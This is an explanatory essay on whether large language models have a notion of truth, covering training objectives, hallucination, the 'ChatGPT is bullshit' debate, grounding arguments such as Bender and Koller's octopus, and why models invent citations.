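# Do large language models have a notion of truth? The evidence from citations, fact-checking and the review of new work

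## What would it mean for a language model to have a notion of truth?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values called weights, and it learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. People use these models to look up facts, check claims and comment on drafts. Their answers on familiar topics are mostly right, but they also cite articles that don't exist, attribute real articles to the wrong authors and deny that events after their training ended took place, often in the same confident tone as when they are right. Researchers call a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact a *hallucination*.

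When language models get facts wrong, a common explanation is that they have no notion of truth, only of what text is likely. According to a University of Maryland blog post about early chatbots, "They have zero idea what's true." Others think the models merely lack the relevant facts, or contain them but fail to use them. These are different claims, but the phrase "notion of truth" is vague enough that people can confuse them.

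### How developers make a model

The first stage is pretraining. Software cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, given the ones before it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might give its highest probability to "be". Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the log loss, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write as

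$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a text, $p$ is the distribution that the training texts come from, and $\hat p(x)$ is the probability the model gives to the text. That probability is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each token, given the tokens before it. So the loss is a sum over tokens, and each token adds minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it.

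Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives a probability of 0.6 to "Canberra" and 0.3 to "Sydney". If the next word in the text is "Canberra", the penalty is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. If the writer mistakenly put "Sydney", the penalty is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20, and training makes "Sydney" more probable. The penalty depends only on the probability the model gave to the word in the text, not on whether the sentence is true. Course slides from Vassar College (2025) define the correct next word as the one that occurs in the text.

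Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. In the second stage, post-training, developers train it further on sample conversations and then on people's rankings of alternative answers, to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Training on these rankings can favour true answers, since raters will presumably mark down falsehoods they spot, but it can also favour other qualities. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and they cannot penalise an error they don't notice.

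Every model also has a training cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Anthropic lists June 2026 as the cutoff for its four current Claude models. If someone asks one of them in December about an event in August, the weights hold no record of it.

The usual remedy is retrieval. Before the model answers, software searches the web or a database and adds the documents it finds to the model's input, leaving the weights unchanged. This gives the model more text to work from, but something still has to determine whether that text is true. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, writes that retrieval can improve accuracy but that hallucinations persist. In a February 2025 case Shao describes, Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears with search results, cited as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers.

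### Predicting text and tracking facts

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, came close to arguing that if truth plays no part in the objective, it plays no part in the model. The correct answer to a question about Neil Armstrong depends on the real world, and the correct answer to one about Frodo's return to the Shire depends on a novel, but the bare model responds to both by generating statistically likely words. Shanahan concluded that it has "no notion of truth or falsehood, properly speaking". *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) states more bluntly that truth and accuracy "are not relevant criteria for the responses".

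But a model trained to predict the next token may still keep track of what is true, because doing so may help it predict. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) compares the model to an investor who cares only about returns but still has beliefs about companies, because such beliefs are how one earns returns. Text that begins "37 × 43 =" mostly continues with 1591, and a network with some way of multiplying will predict such text better than one that has stored only the products it has seen. Much other writing also follows the facts because its writers did. Millière and Buckner call the inference from "its training objective was to predict tokens" to "all it does is predict tokens" the redescription fallacy.

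Still, the investor argument shows only that a model *could* track truth. Levinstein and Herrmann grant that some environments put little pressure on a creature to have accurate beliefs. Human writing is partly such an environment, because writers repeat popular errors and a perfect predictor of their text would repeat them too. *TruthfulQA* (2021) is a set of test questions chosen so that the prediction objective gives a model no incentive to answer correctly, because people so often state the falsehood.

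*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) offers a hypothesis about how a network could learn to separate truth from falsehood when nobody labels anything as true. The hypothesis is that truthful writers share certain features, and so do untruthful ones. A network that can identify which sort of writer produced a passage will predict the rest of it better, and so training gives it a way to sort truth from falsehood. The paper's experiments with artificial arithmetic data suggest that this depends on how the training data are structured. If so, the formula alone cannot settle whether a model makes this distinction, and one has to examine trained models.

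We also have to specify whether we are asking about the bare model or the larger system around it. Shanahan (2024) draws this distinction in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, where he also complains that readers took his earlier paper to be reductionist. The bare model is a function from a sequence of tokens to a set of probabilities, so it can't look things up the way a chatbot with a search tool can.

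### Four senses of the phrase

In the weakest sense, having a notion of truth means using the word "true" correctly. A speaker who does this accepts "it is true that Canberra is the capital" wherever they accept "Canberra is the capital", and understands that a sincere statement may be untrue. Current chatbots use the word correctly with ease, but this is little evidence that they have a notion of truth in any stronger sense, because their training text is full of examples of the usage.

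A thing can also have an internal state that varies with the truth, whether or not it can use language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, the philosopher David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. In a language model, the state would be a pattern of activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a sentence. Researchers look for such patterns with simple classifiers called probes. Such a pattern need not be a belief, because a model might contain information that it doesn't use. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. Anyone who reverses the tips will forecast well, but the reversed tips are not the uncle's beliefs, since he invests on the original ones.

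Adjusting what one says to the evidence is a behavior. A speaker who does it will correct a wrong list of authors after seeing the paper's title page, but will not change the answer just because somebody insists. It also requires some ability to tell good evidence from bad, which was missing in the case of the microscopic bees.

Having a notion of truth could also mean aiming at truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* traces the phrase to Bernard Williams and explains that believing snow is black is defective in a way that imagining it is not. Philosophers disagree about whether this aim is a purpose of the believer, a function of the believer's cognitive system, or a norm that applies to beliefs. The choice matters for machines because a machine can more easily have a function than a purpose. Millière and Buckner report an argument that post-training could give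 a model such a function by selecting internal states for their contribution to factually accurate answers.

A thermometer has an internal state that varies with what is true, but only about temperature. Its reading depends, for example, on whether the room is above 20 degrees. It has no language and doesn't weigh evidence, so a match held to the bulb raises the reading even though the room is no warmer. Because its maker gave it a function, it aims at the right temperature on an undemanding account of aiming, but only the person reading it wants to know the temperature.

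The parrot of the proverb has none of the four, though it may squawk "that's true" at random. Other parrots do better. Alex, the African grey studied in *Acquisition of the same/different concept by an African Grey parrot* (Pepperberg, 1987), could tell more than 80 objects apart by name and answer questions about what was the same or different in a pair. The parrot in Robert Brandom's well-known example, discussed in Wanderer's *Parrots*, reliably says "that's red" when red things are present, so it has a truth-sensitive state for at least redness.

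A careless historian at dinner may confidently give a wrong date without stopping to think, despite using the word "true" properly, having the right date somewhere in memory, and being able to give it on seeing the book. The historian aims to believe what is true, as anyone does, but that evening isn't trying to say what is true. Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit describes this kind of talk. A model that errs like the historian is very different from one that errs like a parrot repeating words it doesn't understand, though both may print the same false sentence.

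### Three explanations of an error

A language model's errors might be explained in three ways. *Missing information* means that the relevant facts were absent or rare in its training data and nobody supplied them. *Missing truth signal* means that nothing in the model separates true statements from merely plausible ones. *Unused truth signal* means that the model holds information about what is true, but its training or instructions do not make it act on it.

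Anecdotes rarely decide between these explanations. The Maryland post describes ChatGPT naming *Snow White* (1937) as the first feature-length animated film, then agreeing that *El Apostol* (1917) was first when the user mentioned it. The post takes this as a sign that the model has only word probabilities. But the model apparently had some information about the earlier film that it failed to use, which looks more like an unused signal. It may also have simply agreed with the user. Telling the explanations apart requires cases where they predict different results.

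| | Missing information | Missing truth signal | Unused truth signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do errors cluster on rare or recent matters? | Yes, strongly | Partly; also on familiar matters where a falsehood is the likelier text | Not especially; also on questions that the model gets right in another wording |
| Do errors vanish once the model has the evidence? | Yes | Answers follow the supplied text, sound or not | Some persist; others vanish without new evidence |
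| Do activations separate true from false? | Yes, for facts in the training data | No, beyond differences of wording and popularity | Yes, even when the answer is false |
| Does rewarding "I don't know" change behaviour? | It adds no right answers; it removes wrong ones if the model registers its ignorance | It removes right and wrong answers alike | It removes mostly wrong answers |

Kalai and colleagues consider arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model cannot work out from patterns in the data. They show that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should be expected to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that do not exist, likewise treats it as well established that models fabricate more about rarer concepts. This pattern fits the view that models err because they lack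 information, but it does not refute the rival view that they have no truth signal, since a model without one would also do worst on subjects with the least training text. Errors on familiar subjects are better evidence for choosing between the two views.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) includes a test that gives a model a document and asks for a value the document does not contain. The model has all the relevant information, so if it invents a value, a lack of information is a poor explanation.

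A pattern in a model's activations that separates true sentences from false ones may instead be tracking what people commonly believe. Researchers also don't agree that the activations hold much information that the model's answers lack. The full title of *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) ends with "Mostly Not".

As for abstention, most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues propose to tell the model a confidence threshold $t$ and to charge $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is $q$, answering then earns on average

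$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $q$ is greater than $t$. With $t$ at 0.9, a mistake costs nine points. A model can profit from this rule only if something inside it keeps track of $q$.

When a model abstains more often, it matters whether it withholds wrong answers or correct ones. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a small test on three older OpenAI models. An instruction to abstain, combined with a filter on the output, cut the share of questions that the models wrongly answered to between 0 and 4 per cent, but two of the three also declined 10 per cent of the questions that they could have answered. A companion test of 100 questions could not measure this loss, because abstaining was the right response to every question and a program that always declined would have scored perfectly.

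### One wrong answer, three ways

Suppose someone asks a model with no search tool who wrote *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, and it answers "Azaria and Mitchell". The answer is wrong, because Levinstein and Herrmann wrote the paper, but it isn't random. Azaria and Mitchell are real researchers, and the paper discusses their method at length, so their names appear in text related to it.

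If the model got the names wrong because it lacked information, the title and the correct names appeared together too rarely in the training data for it to learn the pairing. The same model should then correctly name who wrote famous papers, and pasting in the first page should fix the error. If the model has no truth signal, it only ever produces names that suit the topic. It should then be just as likely to confirm that Azaria and Mitchell wrote the paper, and a doctored first page should change its answer as much as a genuine one, even when other evidence in its context exposes the forgery.

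If a model has the signal but doesn't use it, it should produce the right names under other conditions. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, 2026) sorts wrong answers by whether any rewording of the question with the same meaning recovers the correct answer. By Kim's count, most recent papers on hallucination don't separate the two kinds of error. The test is better at showing that a model has a fact than that it lacks one, since a fact that no rewording brings out may still be stored where no prompt reaches it.

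The explanations can also combine, because a wrong answer contains two failures. The model did not produce the right names, and it did not say that it didn't know them. Missing information explains only the first. In May 2025, for example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. It plainly lacked the date, but we can't tell from those replies whether it also lacked any sign that it was guessing, or had one and answered anyway.

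## Are language models indifferent to truth and cut off from the world?

There are two well-known arguments, based on how developers build language models, that a model can't have much of a notion of truth, however accurate it becomes. The first is that a model is indifferent to whether its sentences are true, so even its correct answers are bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense. The second is that a model that learns only from text has no contact with the things the text is about, so its sentences mean something only to the people who read them.

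### Frankfurt's bullshitter

Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986) contrasts the bullshitter with the liar. A liar tries to lead the listener away from what he thinks is true, so he has to keep track of the truth, which the bullshitter doesn't bother to do. In a passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, Frankfurt writes that the bullshitter hides how little it matters to him whether his statements are true.

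Fisher (2024) breaks the account into four conditions, following a summary by the philosopher Andreas Stokke. A bullshitter is indifferent to whether what she says is true and to what her audience believes, but she intends to deceive the audience into thinking that she isn't bullshitting. The fourth condition is that bullshitting and lying are incompatible. Fisher's example is a visiting politician who tells residents that the people are what makes their town wonderful, without knowing or caring whether that is true. The claim may well be true and still be bullshit, so a chatbot's accuracy does not by itself show that it isn't bullshitting.

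Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, accused ChatGPT of indifference to truth in their 2024 paper "ChatGPT is bullshit". They define bullshit as speech produced with this indifference. They call it *hard bullshit* if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, and *soft bullshit* otherwise. Some of Frankfurt's examples seem to be soft. For example, Fania Pascal told her friend Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over, but she presumably wasn't trying to deceive him about how much she knew about such dogs.

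Their argument that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit runs roughly as follows:

1. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it has none.
2. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths.
3. If it has some, they match its design, which is to produce text that looks like a person's. This requires the text to be convincing, which is different from intending to convey truths.
4. Anything that produces statements without intending to convey truths is indifferent to whether they are true.
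5. So ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth of its statements, and they are soft bullshit.

Hicks and his co-authors accept that true sentences will often be the likely ones, since human writers are right more often than chance. But they argue that a human bullshitter can also do better than chance, because some truth helps make a story convincing. They also acknowledge that a rock has no intention to convey truths, and nobody calls rocks bullshitters. They say ChatGPT is different because it produces text that looks like assertion, and its makers designed it to convince.

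They are more tentative about hard bullshit, and grant that the case for it depends on controversial views about minds. Developers produce a chatbot through a process much like artificial selection, and some philosophers hold that selection can give a thing functions that resemble intentions. If ChatGPT's function is to imitate a human speaker, then it has something like the intention to pass for a being with beliefs and an agenda. That would meet Frankfurt's requirement that a bullshitter deceive people about what he is up to.

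The paper also makes a testable practical claim. If chatbot errors were like hallucinations, connecting the chatbot to good sources should cure them. The paper reports that such attempts had not worked well. GPT-4, for example, often failed to phrase a problem in a form that the mathematical program Wolfram Alpha would accept. The paper explains that a model writes a database query the way it writes everything else, by estimating what such a query usually looks like.

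### Must a chatbot bullshit?

Fisher agrees that the comparison with bullshitters is broadly right but thinks that Frankfurt's definition doesn't fit a machine. Indifference sounds like a state of mind, which a mindless program would lack. Even if it only means the absence of a concern, a bullshitter still has to say something, and that normally requires the right intentions. Wind in the trees may sound like "shhh", but the wind hasn't told anyone to be quiet, so there is no statement whose truth it could be indifferent to. The same is true of ChatGPT if it has no intentions.

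Fisher therefore offers a definition that mentions no mental states. *Mindless bullshitting* is responding to a request for facts with a statement without first assessing whether it is true or false. On Fisher's account, a model that only generates one word after another does this all the time, but a model with a checking procedure need not. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond. It described a garden party in the summer of 1992 where Major lost his footing, got soaked and took it with good humour. In November it answered the same request by saying that no such incident was on record. Fisher doesn't know what had changed, and other users could still get invented stories, but the second reply shows what a model with guardrails might do. Software could compare a draft answer with online sources before the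 user sees it, or pass calculations to a program that computes them.

This reply is effective against the claim that chatbots bullshit by nature, but the standard it sets for checking is low. According to Fisher, neither the answer nor the sources have to be good, just as a person who relies on poor evidence may be wrong without bullshitting. A search summary that repeated the April Fool's story about microscopic bees would pass, as long as it took the story from a source. Fisher's definition separates systems that check from those that don't, but a system that checks may still be unable to tell a sound source from a joke.

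Fisher's definition also leaves an empirical question open. Fisher writes that "as far as we know" models assess only how probable the next word is. But if part of the network registered whether a statement was true, and this affected which words the model produced, the model would have assessed the statement without any outside check. Researchers have to look at the activations to find out whether this happens.

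David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan criticized the Glasgow argument in 2025, and Wyatt sets out three of their objections in the lecture slides *Output first*. First, developers fine-tune some models for correctness, and these models appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. Second, comparing a model to a human bullshitter treats it too much like a person, because the human could care about the truth and it is doubtful that a model could. Third, the argument is too broad, because it applies to everything a model writes. Wyatt compares a list of five articles that don't exist with a referee report that describes real flaws in a draft. Both are bullshit on the Glasgow account, but most people would use the word only for the list.

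Gunkel and Coghlan prefer to apply the word "bullshit" to outputs. Wyatt says a statement offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. This definition fits an example from the philosopher Florian Cova, in which a menu advertises the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence and the waiter brings sardines in oil. The name has some connection with the dish but doesn't help the customer choose.

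The definition separates useful answers from useless ones, but it also seems to cover honest mistakes, since a careful scholar's wrong reference may not help the reader either. It also can't explain why a model invents articles. Wyatt more or less accepts this by treating gaps in the training data, the architecture and flaws in the prompt as separate questions. The Glasgow argument was meant to be about the process that produces the text, so a definition based only on outputs doesn't address it, though Gunkel and Coghlan's point about fine-tuning bears directly on it.

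In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge (2025) argues that bullshit requires an ulterior motive as well as indifference to truth. Frankfurt's bullshitter disregards the truth in pursuit of something, such as votes or a good grade. An actor rehearsing a script is also indifferent to whether the lines are true, but isn't bullshitting. Chatbots lack the ulterior motive, so Routledge thinks the concept doesn't apply to them. Routledge's longer journal article, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), argues that the replies by Fisher and by Gunkel and Coghlan answered the Glasgow case only in part or not on its own terms, and examines that case through philosophical theories of what artefacts are for.

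Routledge also compares a model to a compass, which helps us find geographic north by tracking the Earth's magnetic field. Similarly, a model can track the most likely next word, and after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and", that word also makes the sentence true. The analogy is good partly because it also suggests where a model will go wrong. A compass points to magnetic north rather than true north, so it can be badly off near the poles. A model that tracked only the most likely wording would be similarly and systematically wrong wherever people usually write something false.

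Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "bullshitting", "hallucinating" and "confabulating" because all three terms come from talk about human minds. Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bullshit in the Language Games played by ChatGPT*, keep the word "bullshit" but treat it as a feature of language use that one can study through statistical analysis of texts.

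Hicks, Humphries and Slater don't seem to have published an answer to these critics. Their July 2024 article in Scientific American, *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, restated their case but came out before the replies by Fisher, Gunkel and Coghlan, and Routledge. In it, they warn that treating programs as agents may shift blame away from the people who make and use them. This worry is fair, but it fits poorly with the argument for hard bullshit, which credits ChatGPT with something like an intention to deceive.

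### From an indifferent objective to an indifferent system

In the Glasgow argument, "indifferent" can mean either that a system has no intention to convey truths or that its output does not depend on what is true. The first can be true without the second. A pocket calculator that printed its results as sentences, such as "seven times eight is fifty-six", would have no intentions, so by the reasoning above its sentences would be soft bullshit. But what it printed would depend entirely on the right answer.

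One could reply that the calculator doesn't produce bullshit because its makers designed it to be accurate. That seems right, but it means that a lack of intentions isn't enough to make something's output bullshit, so the argument depends on the claim that chatbots are designed only to convince. That claim is a reasonable description of pretraining but a questionable one of post-training, which applies other standards.

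Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that the people who rank a model's answers follow explicit norms, which typically include truthfulness, and that some of the questions have a single true answer. Developers then train a second model to predict the rankings and adjust the language model to score well with it. Because the scores depend partly on whether a reply matches the facts, they conclude that this training gives the language model the function of producing factually correct statements. On this view, a false reply is a failure to perform that function, just as a heart that doesn't pump fails to perform its own.

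The Glasgow paper and Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper both accept that selection or training can give a system a function. The Glasgow paper argues that the process selects for sounding human, while Coelho Mollo and Millière think that it also selects for being right. Who is correct depends on what training actually rewarded. A general description of the method can't show this, because the developers may have asked for truthful answers but rewarded persuasive ones.

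So training a model on an objective that doesn't include truth doesn't necessarily make the model indifferent to truth. But post-training doesn't guarantee that the model will track truth, because a system can fail to perform its function. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves give the example of prey animals, which often register a predator when there isn't one. A false alarm harms the animal much less than a missed predator, so its detector can protect the animal while being wrong most of the time.

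### The octopus under the sea

Even a model whose purpose was to tell the truth couldn't do so if its words weren't about anything. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that language models learn the form of language without its meaning, and illustrated this with a thought experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière retell.

Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen what the messages describe, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and begins to answer the castaways itself. Its replies may look sensible. But the octopus has only ever dealt with signals, so it seems that when it sends the signal for "coconut" it isn't talking about coconuts, and the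 castaways supply all the meaning.

Bender and Koller argued that a language model learns only from form, that is, from which strings of symbols occur with which. They took meaning to be a relation between those strings and something outside them, namely what speakers intend to communicate. They argued that nobody can recover that relation from the strings alone, so a model cannot learn what its words mean. They also predicted that its use of language would eventually diverge from that of a speaker who knew. For example, they expected the octopus to fail when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult.

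In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed a similar puzzle when he asked whether a system that knew no language could learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. It could look up a string of shapes, but it would find only more shapes to look up and would never learn what any of them meant. Language models work with vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of dictionary entries, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think the same question arises for them.

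### Referring to things one has never met

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, answer with externalism, a view of reference that the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. According to externalism, what a word refers to depends largely on the chain of past uses that connects the speaker to the thing, so a speaker can refer to something without having encountered it or knowing much about it.

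Their main example is Luke, a logic student who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke reads a single sentence saying that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, and texts the news to a friend. The sentence is false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. Luke has still said something false *about Peano*, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is wrong and fits Gödel instead. If ants happened to trace the same words in the sand, they would not have said anything about anyone. Luke is no more acquainted with Peano than the ants are, but his words refer to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to the man.

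Putnam makes a similar point about ordinary nouns. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but when one of them points at an elm and says "this is a beech", the statement is false rather than meaningless. Their word "beech" refers to beeches because other people, including experts, use it that way.

If this is right, the octopus argument misdescribes the training data. A model is trained on words that people have used to talk about things, not on bare shapes, and the words have that history whether or not the model has any access to it. When a model trained on Luke's sentence outputs that Peano proved incompleteness, the name may refer to Peano just as it does when Luke uses it.

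Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. They think this depends on whether a model belongs to a linguistic community, which they leave open. One reason for doubt is that a speaker may need at least an implicit intention to use a word as others do. A child who talks about the moon has such an intention without being able to describe it, and Mandelkern and Linzen warn against asking more of models than of children. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) presses the objection about intention. It points out that a person can intend to refer to something while knowing nothing of its nature, so externalism shows that reference is possible without such knowledge, but not that it is possible without intention. This seems to be a gap in the externalist case. At the other extreme, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the claim that ChatGPT is a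 complete linguistic and cognitive agent, which would include having intentions.

The reply is also narrower than Bender and Koller's argument. They asked whether a model could learn the relation between words and meanings from text, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask the externalist question of whether its words refer to things, whether or not the model has learned that relation. One can accept that the words refer to things and still doubt that the model understands anything.

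The example of Luke shows that a sentence can be about the world, and so be true or false, even if its producer has never been in contact with the subject. But Luke can't tell that his sentence is false, because he has been given one wrong sentence and has nothing to test it against. Externalism explains how a model could be wrong about Peano, but not how it could notice the error.

### Grounding the numbers inside

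Mandelkern and Linzen deal with the words that a model produces. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask the same question about its internal vectors, and first distinguish five things that people call grounding. A vector for "dog" could be connected to actual dogs (referential grounding), to images or movements stored in the same system (sensorimotor), to other words such as "pet" (relational), to a meaning that two speakers have agreed on in conversation (communicative), or to entries in a database (epistemic). They argue that only the connection to actual dogs solves the problem, because the others connect one representation to another.

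This complicates the common suggestion that models need eyes or a body. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant, the *sensorigraph*, that records everything a person sees, hears and does. A network that learned to continue such recordings would produce streams of experience that nobody could tell from real ones. It would have far more information about coconuts than a text model, but it would still only have learned to predict the next piece of a recording. If prediction from patterns is what cuts the octopus off from the world, it cuts this network off too.

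According to the theories of representation they draw on, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and the system came to use it *because* it carries that information. For instance, certain neurons at the back of the brain respond to edges in the visual scene, and evolution selected them for doing so. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene. Smoke also carries information about fire, but smoke without fire isn't a mistake, because smoke wasn't selected to carry that information.

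Text models can meet the first condition indirectly. People write about what they encounter, and those encounters shape the patterns in their writing. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told us about it, so an indirect connection seems to be enough. Researchers have found that the arrangement of some models' internal vectors matches the arrangement of colours or places. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think such a match is sufficient, because one can find some mapping between almost any two sets of things.

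The second condition is harder to meet. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token correctly, and whether a prediction is correct depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that the ratings in post-training supply the missing connection to the world, since a reply can now fail because it describes the world wrongly. They also think that a prompt can briefly set a similar standard, as when a user lists colour names with their numerical codes and asks for the next code.

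They say they don't claim that the models have "any conception of truth or falsity". *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding is worth if it isn't evidence of understanding. Grounding matters for truth because it means that an internal state can be correct or incorrect about the world. A model without such states could not misjudge a claim at all.

### What raters, checkers and tools add

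The octopus has only old messages to learn from. But if a castaway built each catapult the octopus described, and the octopus got a fish whenever the coconut flew, its replies would come to depend on how wood, rope and coconuts behave, even if it never saw any of them. Current chatbots are more like this second octopus than the original, though the quality of their feedback varies.

Human raters pass on what they themselves know, so their rankings can bring in facts that the text alone may have got wrong. A small calculation shows how much the errors they overlook matter. Suppose a model's answer has a chance $q$ of being right, and that a rater approves every right answer and spots a wrong one with probability $d$. The answer then wins approval with probability

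$$q+(1-q)(1-d)=1-(1-q)d$$

Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, and the rater catches 30 per cent of errors. A confident guess is approved 76 per cent of the time, so it scores better on average than "I don't know" if the rater gives that answer half a mark. If the rater misses more than half of all errors, guessing scores better even when the model is certain to be wrong. Training on such ratings would teach the model to produce answers that are hard to fault.

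An automatic checker raises $d$ to nearly one in the areas where it works. A program can run code against tests or compare a sum with the known result, and how confident the answer sounds has no effect on the outcome. With $d$ at one, the guess in the example earns 0.2, less than the half mark for "I don't know". If "I don't know" earns nothing, guessing is again the better choice. A checker also covers only what its designers thought to test, so code may pass every test and still be wrong. For most claims about history or the contents of an article, no such program exists.

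Tools contribute differently, because they work while the model is answering. A calculator or a search engine returns text that depends on the sum or on what is online now, and the rest of the answer can depend on that text. "ChatGPT is bullshit" objects that the model writes its queries by the same predictive process. That is true, but people also use an ordinary capacity for language to ask questions, and the replies can still be informative. The paper's evidence about Wolfram Alpha comes from GPT-4 in 2023, and later models handle tools much better. But a tool can't ensure that the model gives a good source more weight than a bad one.

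This answers part of the octopus argument. Chatbots no longer learn only from the form of language, and the feedback gives their states a standard of correctness outside the text. A defender of Bender and Koller could reply that ratings and search results still reach the model as numbers and strings. But the same objection would apply to people, since the world reaches a human brain as nerve signals. The part of the argument about communicative intention is harder to answer. A reward for correct answers doesn't obviously make a system *mean* something by them, and a philosopher who thinks meaning requires such intentions can accept every fact about the training and still deny that the model means anything.

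### Which failures the arguments predict

If indifference only means that the model does not intend to convey truths, it gives no reason to expect the model to make errors. "ChatGPT is bullshit" in effect accepts this, since it holds that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when it is right. The argument then classifies the model's text but has no bearing on its reliability.

If indifference means that a model's output doesn't depend on what is true, an indifferent model should repeat popular falsehoods on familiar subjects. When asked for evidence, it should defend a false claim as fluently as a true one, a pattern that the Glasgow authors cite from early studies of chatbots. Most importantly, giving it sources should do little more than bring its wording closer to theirs. A model that reliably accepted sound corrections and resisted unsound ones would be strong evidence against this version of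 the claim. Invented references are weaker evidence of indifference than they look, because a model that lacked the reference and had learned that guessing does better than leaving a blank would also produce them.

The octopus argument made one clear prediction, that a system without experience of objects would fail when asked to do something new with them. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the coconut catapult. This counts against Bender and Koller's version, although the octopus had overheard only two people and a model has read many descriptions of catapults. A fairer test would use a physical problem that nobody had written about. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's own retelling, the castaways may never notice the octopus, so that version predicts no observable failure.

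The octopus argument also makes it hard to say that a model has made an error. If the sentence about Peano means nothing, then it isn't false, and a list of invented articles contains no false claims. Anyone who accuses models of both bullshit and meaninglessness has to address this problem. Hicks, Humphries and Slater note wide agreement that ChatGPT's sentences typically have meaning, and add that even if they don't, we can talk as though they did.

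The octopus argument also doesn't explain why models deny recent events, although it is about being cut off from the world. A castaway who speaks perfect English lacks information about last month's news too, but a lack of information doesn't explain why anyone would insist that an event never happened.

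## Why do language models invent references, and how many reach print?

An invented reference is a citation to a work that does not exist. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027), a paper for a computing education conference, reproduces one that got into print. It credits "Andrzej Boguslawski et al." with an article called "Exploring the Motivational Role of LLMs in Programming Education" in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE, a large symposium in that field. The symposium is real, but its proceedings contain no such article, and the researchers could not find the title anywhere else.

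A model will produce entries like this one when it lacks a suitable reference and has learned to answer anyway. There is a statistical explanation for why models lack references, and they may have learned to answer anyway because of how developers grade them.

### A regular form with arbitrary contents

References follow a pattern of names, year, title and venue, and a network trained on millions of them can reproduce that pattern. It can also predict some of the contents. An article on programming education may well have appeared at the SIGCSE symposium, so a model that has just generated a title on that subject will give SIGCSE a high probability as the venue.

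The authors are harder to predict. No rule connects an article's title to the people who wrote it, so a model can name them reliably only if it has stored that combination, which is unlikely if its training text rarely mentions it. A model that hasn't stored the names still produces surnames, most likely ones that often appear near the topic. The finished reference therefore has the right form, and its parts are plausible together.

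If this account is right, models should make the most mistakes in the parts of a reference that are hardest to predict. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for references on 50 topics in computer science and checked about 108,000 of them field by field. When they requested 15 references at a time, the models gave the right title in 11 to 40 per cent of references, but none gave the right authors in more than 14 per cent. The citation style made no measurable difference. Accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list and fell as the researchers asked for longer lists, as one would expect if a model had stored three suitable works and had to list fifteen.

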